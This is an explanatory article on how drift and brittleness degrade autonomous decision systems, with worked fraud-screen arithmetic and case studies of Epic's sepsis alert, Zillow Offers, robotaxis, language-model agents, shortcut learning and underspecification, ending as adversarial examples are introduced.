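# Model drift and brittleness in autonomous decision systems under changing incentives and adversarial adaptation

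## Autonomous decision systems and what they assume about the future

An autonomous decision system is software that turns data into decisions or actions that take effect without a person deciding each case. Banks use such systems to block suspicious payments, welfare agencies use them to work out who receives a benefit, and taxi companies use them to drive cars. Developers build most of them by fitting a statistical model to records of past cases, so the quality of the decisions depends on how closely current cases resemble those records, and the resemblance tends to fade over time. Researchers use "drift" to mean any difference that develops over time between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. They call a system "brittle" when a small or unusual change in its input makes it perform much worse.

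Lawyers and regulators define autonomous decision systems differently. EPIC's *What's in a name?*, a survey of regulatory definitions by an American privacy group, finds no consensus and argues for a broad definition that includes simple tools. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, also counts programs that follow fixed rules and contain no AI. A broad definition is useful here because hand-written rules can go out of date just as trained models can. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, from the British data protection regulator, focuses on whether a decision is based solely on automated processing, with no meaningful human involvement, and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

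Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision about how far a system should run without its user. Developers may require a capable system to ask before every step, or let a poor one run unattended overnight.

A payment fraud screen is a simple autonomous decision system. It computes a risk score for each payment as it arrives and blocks the payment if the score is too high. Nobody at the bank looks at most payments. A robotaxi makes a long series of decisions on every trip, with no driver aboard to correct them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Alphabet's Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. The newest of the three examples is the software agent, a language model (a program trained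 on large amounts of text) with a set of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents by those tools, which let them run code, call other programs or send messages. Nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from customers of its Claude models were for software engineering.

Full autonomy may be more common than firms report. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports a 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms, in which 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey is two years old, and firms may misjudge their own practice. The ICO interviewed 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated hiring decisions without realizing it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against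 automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

### Training, testing and deployment

Developers start from past cases whose outcomes are now known. These outcomes, called labels, are the ground truth against which they score the system's decisions. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes this approach for card payments. Each payment is represented by a list of numbers *x*, which records features such as the amount and the terminal, and a label *y* marks it as fraudulent or genuine. Training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two kinds of payment in the old data. One part of the system trains on transactions old enough for the bank to treat their labels as known. This part learns with a delay, because a cardholder may take weeks to notice a theft. A second part learns from the system's own alerts once investigators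 have checked and labelled them, which helps the system keep up when the signs of fraud change.

Developers set some payments aside before training and test the model on these held-out cases, because a model that had memorised its training payments would score well on them and fail on new ones. They often split the payments at random, so both sets contain the same months, customers and kinds of fraud. If the result is good enough, the bank deploys the screen, which means connecting it to live payments and letting its decisions take effect.

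Testing a software agent follows the same logic more loosely. One common test, which Feng and colleagues cite, is OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks in popular web and desktop applications. People chose these tasks rather than sampling them at random from what users will later ask for, so a test score is weaker evidence of performance in use than it is for the payment screen.

### Counting the errors of a payment screen

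Suppose that a screen checks 100,000 payments a day, of which 500 are fraudulent. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are of the kind the system is built to detect, is 0.5%. The screen scores each payment from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score above a decision threshold, a cut-off the bank chooses. A day's decisions are as follows.

| | Flagged and blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
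| Fraudulent | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,395 | 98,605 | 100,000 |

The 100 frauds that get through are missed cases, and the 995 honest payments that the screen blocks are false alarms. Recall is the share of frauds that the screen catches, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 400 of 1,395, or 29%. About seven in ten blocked payments are therefore honest, even though the screen blocks only 1% of honest payments. Honest payments outnumber frauds by 199 to 1, so 1% of them is more than all the frauds combined.

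Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides this. The screen is right 98.9% of the time, but one that never blocked anything would be right 99.5% of the time and catch no fraud. *Empirical study of Machine Learning Classifier Evaluation Metrics behavior* (2022) rejects accuracy as a way to compare fraud models for this reason.

The link between precision and the base rate fits in one line. Write π for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of honest payments that the screen flags:

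precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

With π = 0.005, *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.01, the result is 0.004 / 0.01395, or 29%. The bank can influence *r* and *f* through its choice of model and threshold, but π depends mostly on how many criminals are at work. The example's 0.5% is also high. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) puts the highest fraud rate of any payment type in Cyprus at 0.016% of transactions in the first half of 2025. At that rate, 100,000 payments would include 16 frauds. The same screen would catch about 13 of them and still block some 1,000 honest payments, so little more than 1% of its flags would be correct. A real screen has to raise far fewer false alarms than the one in the example, or have a lower recall.

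Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. *Credit Card Fraud Detection in e-Commerce* (2018) shows that, on two days of European card payments from September 2013, precision stayed high until the method was catching 40% of the frauds, then dropped. A bank can choose its threshold by comparing the costs of the two errors. If the score is a reliable probability *p* of fraud, blocking is cheaper when *p* × (cost of a missed fraud) exceeds (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). A bank for which a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a wrongly blocked payment would set its threshold at 0.1. Other banks base the number of alerts on how many investigators they employ. The system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* raises a small fixed number of alerts each day, regardless of the scores.

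### What the test score assumes

Suppose the figures in the table came from a held-out test. They apply to next month only if next month's payments come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of payment, and each outcome, occurs as often as it did in the test period. The test and future payments would then differ only by chance. With 500 frauds in the test, treated as independent, the standard error of recall is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The bank could expect a long-run recall between 76% and 84%. A test four times as large would halve that margin.

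The test measures performance under *P*, the distribution its cases were drawn from, while the bank's losses depend on performance under *Q*, the distribution of cases the screen handles in use. When the two differ, adding test cases from the old period makes the estimate of performance under *P* more precise but does not correct for the difference.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, starts from this dependence on a stable past. It notes that testing happens at set moments before deployment and under controlled conditions, whereas the system then runs on live data for as long as the operator keeps it. Labels often arrive late or only for some cases, so recall can fall for a while before anyone can calculate it. The review also cites practitioners' reports that many shifts in the data do no harm. If live data has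 the same distribution as the test data, the test score is informative, but a system can keep performing well even when the distributions differ.

The EDPS briefing identifies as flawed the assumption that automated systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected. A self-driving car may need road markings that are missing or worn, or that somebody has altered. The briefing cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The EDPS attributes the failure to lighting and obstacles that were rare in the training data.

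The operator can also change the distribution by using the system somewhere new. Waymo's driverless service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October the company added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Every new district has different junctions, weather and driving habits. Some change is visible even in the summary figures for California, where Hubbard found that the average passenger trip lengthened from 3.93 to 4.25 miles between the second and third quarters of 2026. Over the same period, Waymo reported that collisions fell from 291 to 201 while miles driven rose 18%, so a shift in the mix of cases need not make the recorded results worse.

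### Approving decisions and watching them

People oversee these systems in two main ways, commonly called human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" (datos.gob.es, 2026). A human in the loop approves or corrects each proposal before it takes effect, like an official who signs every benefit decision drafted by software. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. In an example from datos.gob.es, the Spanish government's open data portal, a bank's software blocks suspicious transactions, and an analyst can review and reverse the blocks.

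The volume of decisions often determines which form of review is possible. At 30 seconds a payment, approving all 100,000 payments in the example would take 833 hours a day, the work of about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the 1,395 flags at five minutes each would take about 15 people. These analysts can release honest payments that the screen has blocked, but they never see the 100 frauds it missed, so this kind of review corrects false alarms and leaves recall unchanged.

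Robotaxis and agents fall between the two pure forms. Nobody approves a robotaxi's turns, but Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, about 4 for every 100 rides. Feng and colleagues describe some agents that request approval only for consequential actions or when they cannot proceed, and others that give the user only an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

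As users of an agent gain experience, they may also move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting when needed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for approval of each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets these changes as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that interruptions rose partly because users who approve every step have little need to interrupt. The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, come from one product, and do not show whether users intervened at the right moments. Long experience with a system that seldom fails can also make people less watchful.

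The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person is formally responsible for the decision. A bank or an employer may then wrongly believe that someone is checking the model's outputs as conditions change.

### Three sources of change

Much of the difference between next month's payments and the test data has causes unrelated to the screen, such as holidays, new kinds of shop and rising prices. Leest and colleagues give the example of a competitor's flash sale that changes how a website's younger customers behave, which breaks the assumptions of a model that predicts which customers will leave. They distinguish such changes in the environment from faults in an organisation's own data pipeline, such as an unannounced format change, which can trigger the same statistical alarm even though customers'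 behaviour has not changed.

The screen itself causes other changes. If it keeps blocking a customer's large transfers, she may start splitting them into small ones. She isn't trying to cheat anyone and is only responding to the incentive the screen created, but the bank's records now contain a pattern of payments that the training data lacked.

Opponents go further and look for payments that the screen gets wrong. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2025), in a joint report with the European Central Bank, found that the stronger identity checks required by European law still work against the frauds they were designed to stop. But fraud cost €4.2 billion in the European Economic Area in 2024, up from €3.5 billion the year before, while staying at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Criminals increasingly manipulate the payer. When they persuade an account holder to send the money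 herself, she passes every identity check, and the signs of a stolen card are absent.

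## Drift: how the world moves away from the training data

The payment screen's test score reflects its performance on live payments only while those payments come from the same distribution as the test data. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes and the patterns the model learned still hold, but sometimes the patterns no longer hold.

Each payment has features *x* and an outcome *y*, either fraudulent or honest. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

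*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is how common each kind of payment is, and *p*(*y*) is how common fraud is (the base rate). The term *p*(*y* | *x*) is the chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent, and *p*(*x* | *y*) describes what fraudulent and honest payments each look like.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical systems degrade, defines three kinds of drift by what changes. In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same, as when a hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients for younger ones and the same signs still point to the same disease. In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, an outbreak makes a disease more common, but each case looks the same as before. In concept drift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes. For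 example, a new clinical guideline can change the diagnosis that a given set of test results leads to.

These definitions overlap. If fraud becomes rarer but each fraud looks the same as before, the chance of fraud falls for every payment, so label shift also changes *p*(*y* | *x*). But the odds of fraud fall by the same factor for all payments, so a single factor can correct for the change. It is useful to reserve the term concept drift for changes that cannot be corrected this way.

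### The payment screen under each kind of drift

In the earlier example, the screen checked 100,000 payments a day, caught 400 of 500 frauds and blocked 995 honest payments. Suppose the police arrest a gang and fraud falls to 250 cases a day. This is label shift. The screen still catches 80% of frauds, or 200, and still blocks 1% of honest payments, now about 998. Its precision drops from 29% to about 17%, although the model has not changed.

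The scores also stop being reliable probabilities. Halving the number of frauds roughly halves the odds of fraud for every payment, so a score of 0.5 now corresponds to a true chance of about one in three. A bank that still uses the earlier threshold of 0.1 will block some payments that have only about a 5% chance of being fraudulent. It can correct this without retraining the model by raising the threshold to about 0.18.

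To illustrate covariate shift, suppose 20% of payments are online purchases, and the screen wrongly blocks 3% of honest online payments but only 0.5% of the others. The average is 1%, as before. Before Christmas the online share doubles to 40%. Fraud remains equally common in both groups, and the screen still catches 80% of it in each. The false alarm rate rises to 1.5%, or about 1,493 honest payments a day, and precision falls to 21%. Every score may be as accurate as before, but the bank is receiving more of the payments for which the screen is worse at telling honest from fraudulent. Covariate shift does more harm when the new payments are of a kind that was rare in training, because their scores rest on few examples.

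Concept drift could come from the deceptions described earlier, in which criminals persuade an account holder to send the money herself. A transfer from her own phone with the correct password used to be almost certainly honest, but now it sometimes isn't. If 200 of the 500 daily frauds are of this kind and the screen catches only 10% of them, it catches 260 frauds in total, and recall falls to 52%. Moving the threshold helps little, because the new frauds score like honest payments.

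| | Frauds | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 500 | 400 | 995 | 80% | 29% |
| Label shift | 250 | 200 | 998 | 80% | 17% |
| Covariate shift | 500 | 400 | 1,493 | 80% | 21% |
| Concept drift | 500 | 260 | 995 | 52% | 21% |

Daily flags fall from 1,395 to about 1,200 when fraud becomes rarer, and to about 1,255 when a new method of fraud appears. An analyst who only counts flags could therefore conclude that fraud has declined when the screen is missing nearly half of it. Real data are even harder to interpret because, as Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens*, the kinds of drift rarely occur alone.

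### Timing, and faults that resemble drift

Drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring. A pandemic or a new law can change the data within days. Guan and colleagues warn that a slow decline may go unnoticed unless somebody monitors the system continuously.

Recurring drift usually follows the seasons. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found yearly cycles in the errors of models that predicted flight delays and hospital waiting times, although the original data showed no seasonal pattern. On their weather data, a neural network's errors were more strongly periodic and had higher peaks when it was trained on three months of records than when it was trained on a full year. Whether a seasonal change counts as drift therefore depends partly on the training period the developer chooses. For example, a payment-screening model trained on data from March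 to September has no examples of December shopping, which three full years of data would include.

Faults in the data pipeline can look the same in the statistics as changes in the world. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter to a medical journal, warns that routine updates to a hospital's record software can change the internal definition of a variable, so that a model receives something different under the old name. The letter counts this as dataset shift, but it needs a different remedy from a change in the world. If a card network starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros, a €20 purchase reaches the screen as 2,000. The bank should repair the feed, because retraining on the faulty records would fit the model to the error, and the model would then fail when somebody fixed the feed.

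### Whether every deployed model decays

Practitioners often treat decay as inevitable. They reason that training fixes a model's rules using data from one period, while the conditions behind those data keep changing. They also assume that the changes affect the cases on which the model's decisions depend and that nobody updates the model. They conclude that errors grow as the model ages.

A model that nobody updates has fixed rules, and conditions change almost everywhere that people are involved, but the changes don't always do harm. In their review of monitoring, Leest and colleagues noted that practitioners report many harmless shifts. Some changes even improve the results. For example, if fraud doubled to 1,000 cases a day and each case looked the same as before, the payment screen's precision would rise from 29% to 45%.

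Vela and colleagues ran the best-known test of the general claim. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather, which gave 128 pairs. They simulated 20,000 deployments, each with a random start date and a random model age, and trained each model on one year of data. Their measure was the relative error

*E*(*d*) = MSE(*t* + *d*) / MSE(*t*)

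where MSE is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, *t* is the date of training and *d* is the age of the model. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled. The researchers observed degradation in 91% of the pairs. Some models got worse steadily, while others performed well for a year and then failed abruptly. In a further group the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened, so an average would have hidden the problem.

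Decay is not universal, since the other 9% of pairs did not degrade, and some models kept almost the same error for several years. The 91% is also a count of pairs, so it does not measure how many lost enough accuracy to matter to a user.

Vela and colleagues go further and argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. They cite a neural network that deteriorated after a year on a dataset where a simple linear model stayed accurate. This is good evidence that some models are more sensitive to change than others, but weaker evidence that a model can age without drift. If *p*(*x*, *y*) stayed exactly the same, a fixed model would have the same expected error every day. The researchers chose datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but *p*(*y* | *x*) could still have changed slowly. The evidence supports the more modest claim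 that most models left alone get worse, and that the dataset alone does not determine how soon.

### Measured rates of decay

Holzinger and Colletti compared types of model on three long records. They trained each model on all data up to period *i*, tested it on every period *j*, and recorded the scores in a grid. The average of the cells where *i* = *j* is the score a developer would see at the time of training. Decay is that average minus the average of the cells where *j* comes after *i*.

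One task was to tell male from female students in 37,921 American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Two convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns in an image, started at about 93% accuracy and lost nearly 14 percentage points on portraits from later years. The smallest of the simpler networks, which treat the image as an unstructured list of numbers, lost only 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the details that best separate the two groups in one period, such as those around the eyes, are also the most likely to change. They advise developers to consider both how well a model scores at the start and how long it will run between updates.

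The convolutional networks lost more accuracy but still averaged 79% on later years, while the simpler network fell from about 69% to 62%. They lost that lead only on the most distant years, where every model was close to guessing. A bank that retrains every few months may therefore do better with the more accurate model, even if its accuracy falls faster.

On another task, sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Holzinger and Colletti think the loss was small because they built the classifiers on a pretrained language model that already covered the vocabulary of later years.

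Decay can be much faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier of questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Without retraining, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. A model that had only lost its information would drift towards 0.5. Below that, the classifier was ranking cases in the wrong order more often than not, which suggests that some of the patterns it had learned had reversed. Retraining every 13 weeks raised the AUC to around 0.80 each time, but it mostly lay between 0.65 and 0.70 in the intervening weeks, so quarterly updates were too slow to keep the classifier at its best. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) makes a similar comparison over a longer period and shows a widening gap between a model trained once in January 2012 and one updated every month.

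The choice of measure also affects whether a model appears to decay. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration, meaning the match between predicted and actual risks, got worse. Label shift, a change in how common the outcome is, would produce that pattern on its own. AUC measures ranking and does not depend on the proportion of positive cases, whereas a predicted risk of 20% becomes wrong when the disease becomes much rarer. The kidney study found changes both in event rates and in the link between predictors and outcomes. Averages can also hide cases where one group of people accounts for most of the loss in performance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a method for finding such groups.

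None of these studies ranks the kinds of shift by the damage they do. The larger losses were on the portraits, which Holzinger and Colletti associate with covariate shift and concept drift, meaning that the link between input and outcome had probably changed. They associate the scientific papers with label and covariate shift. But the portraits span a century and the papers only 25 years, and the two tasks use different measures of performance, so concept drift may not explain the difference. There is a better case that concept drift is the hardest kind to repair. A bank can correct for label shift with a new threshold if it can estimate the new base rate, but to learn a new link between payments and fraud it needs newly labelled cases, which arrive late.

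### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it is high. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Clinicians decide on treatment, but the model sends alerts without anyone approving them.

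*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Its precision was therefore about 12%. Epic's own studies at three sites had put the AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which calculates a pooled AUC of 0.65 from outside studies.

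Some drift since 2015 may have contributed to this gap, but comparing the two figures cannot separate it from other causes. Michigan's figure comes from one health system and Epic's from three sites, and neither followed the model at one hospital over time. The two groups also defined sepsis differently, so they scored the model against different ground truth. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

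The pandemic provides better evidence of change over time. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many.

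Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This is covariate shift, and it explains part of the rise. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have covered 14% of the smaller population. The remaining rise, from 14% to 21%, required more patients with high scores. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that withdrew the model, believe that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues showed that the model's behaviour changed within weeks and that staff had more alerts to handle. They did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

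Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on the same patients at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. The new version uses a different type of model, and each site tuned it on its own records, so the improvement can't be attributed to newer data alone. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

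### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes directly in 2018 to repair and resell within months. The business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. On November 2, 2021, the company announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million on its homes for the third quarter, because it had bought them for more than it now expected to receive. It expected a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. The homes division lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, when Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). A sale price is the ground truth for a forecast, so the company was buying homes much faster than it could check its recent forecasts.

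On the Zillow Group (2021) earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the company had aimed to keep its margin on each home within 2 percentage points of breaking even. It instead gained 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton said the forecasts had missed in both directions by more than the company had thought possible. He refused to excuse the errors as a one-off effect of the pandemic, because he expected similar disruptions in future. He also said shortages of labour and renovation capacity had kept homes on the company's books for longer, which exposed it to further price changes.

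Later interpretations of Zillow Offers' closure differ. Economist Ali Wolf said that "COVID broke our models" in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, which amounts to blaming drift. The market turned sharply at the time. Annual growth in the number of homes sold in the $250,000 to $500,000 price range fell from 48% in May 2021 to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021).

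Investors who sued the company blame people more than the model. They allege that managers started "Project Ketchup" to catch up with competitors, and that it added human-driven "overlays" to the algorithm's prices. Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*, a case summary, puts the alleged increases at 4 to 8 percentage points. That is about the loss per home the company expected in the fourth quarter. If the allegation is true, the algorithm's own forecasts may have been much less wrong than the results suggest. The allegations are still unproven. A federal judge largely refused to dismiss the case in December 2022 and has set the trial for September 2027, as Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports.

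Housing analysts contributed to the offers even before the alleged overlays, according to the *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), which cites the complaint. Zillow Offers was therefore not fully autonomous. Selection could also have caused losses without any drift. Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. Sellers are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a model that was right on average across all homes could still have overpaid for the ones the company bought. The documented losses establish that the forecasts and the business built on them failed together, but not how much a changing market contributed.

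### Drift in language-model agents

In all these cases the model stayed fixed while the data changed. With a software agent, the system itself may also change. The agent's action depends on the user's request *x*, the version of the language model, the operator's written instructions and the tools it can use. Its behaviour can therefore change even when the distribution of requests stays the same.

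Suppliers sometimes replace the model behind a service without changing its name. A review by Guan and colleagues cites a study that gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, questions from a radiology examination and repeated them several months later. Its answers differed 25.5% of the time. This figure doesn't measure decay, because the new answers weren't necessarily worse and language models can vary their answers even without an update. The review also cites a broader evaluation in which GPT-4 became worse at following instructions over time, and suggests that an update meant to improve one ability can weaken another. Suppliers have since replaced the models in these studies, but an operator who tests an agent in spring could still end up running a different one by autumn.

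An operator can avoid such surprises by staying on a fixed version, if the supplier offers one. The model's knowledge then goes out of date, a problem Guan and colleagues call knowledge staleness. In medicine, an old model may apply diagnostic criteria that doctors have abandoned. Operators have to weigh the risk of an outdated model against the risk that an update changes something they rely on.

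Changes to an agent's tools or instructions can also cause drift. Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle payment disputes. If programmers change the order in which its search tool returns transactions, the agent might refund the wrong one. If a manager adds an instruction to keep replies short, the agent might stop asking for details it needs. Neither change involves the customers or the language model, and testing the model alone would miss both.

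Agents can also get worse during a single long task, which differs from drift because it happens even when conditions don't change over time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine language models on tasks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Seven succeeded every time at 2 steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time at 16. The models were small or dated from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents now in use. The two problems can combine. If users come to trust an agent and give it longer tasks, the mix of requests shifts towards those it fails most often, and its overall success rate falls even though its model, tools and instructions are unchanged.

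## Brittleness: failure under small or unusual changes

Drift is a change in the data a system receives, while brittleness is a property of the model that determines how much damage a change does. On the later portraits in Holzinger and Colletti's study, one type of network lost about twice as much accuracy as another, although the change in data was the same for both. A brittle model can run for years without trouble if nothing exposes the weakness. It can also fail on a single odd input when the data as a whole have not drifted.

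Suppose a bank tests two fraud screens on the same held-out data. Both catch 400 of 500 frauds and block 995 of 99,500 legitimate payments. The first compares each payment with the customer's spending habits, which works because someone other than the owner is spending when a theft occurs. The second looks for a browser setting that a popular fraud tool leaves behind and that 1% of honest customers also use. If the tool's makers change the setting to a more common one, the first screen still catches 400 frauds, but the second catches almost none.

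Both screens faced the same small change. The browser setting was no longer linked to fraud, but spending habits still were. The bank could not have learned of this risk from the test, because the setting was as good a sign of fraud as the habits were throughout the period the test covered. Relying on a cause protects a model only from changes that leave that cause in place, so the first screen can also fail. It may miss a fraud in which a criminal persuades the customer to make a payment that looks normal for her.

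### Shortcut learning

The second screen uses what researchers call a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under different conditions. Its example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers move the shapes around, it does no better than random guessing.

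At least three rules fit the training pictures: the shape, the number of white pixels (the stars are larger) and the position. Training adjusts the network until it makes few errors, which it can do by learning any of these rules. Nothing in the pictures indicates that shape is the rule people care about. The held-out pictures have the same layout, so a network that learned position passes the test, and the mistake appears only when a shape is outside its usual position.

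Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. The researchers argue that larger datasets do not remove the problem, because many shortcuts come from natural relationships that persist however many photographs a developer collects, such as cows usually standing on grass.

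Systems that act can take shortcuts too. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Such models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks that differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. When the researchers moved the objects further or changed the task slightly, the success rate fell to or near zero in most cases. After they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood. The arm also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

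That last result complicates the testing of brittleness, because a robot that ignores its instructions will score just as well when somebody rewords them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports the same pattern. Performance fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to factors such as the camera angle, but hardly moved when the wording changed, because the models tended to ignore the wording altogether.

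### Underspecification

Models can learn the wrong rule through shortcuts, but two models trained in the same way on the same data can also fail differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details then determine which model the developer gets.

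Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast the disease spreads from each infected person and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so both fit the first weeks equally well, and more data from those weeks would not show which is right. But the standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

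D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in large networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the network's starting values. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Copies that did slightly better on the ordinary photographs were not reliably better on the pixelated ones.

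A larger classifier trained on far more data was more accurate on both sets, but the spread between its copies still grew about ninefold on the pixelated photographs. The researchers found similar effects in medicine. Ten versions of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

These models are six years old, and the figures are little guide to the accuracy of current ones. The argument still applies whenever a developer picks a model by its held-out score alone. When training is underspecified, some of the equally accurate models may already behave as intended, and a developer can find them with additional tests. This remedy isn't available for every shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the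 doctor's judgment, so a model that ignored them would score lower on the ordinary test, and every well-trained copy is likely to use them.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. The best-known ones are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an otherwise accurate classifier name the wrong object.

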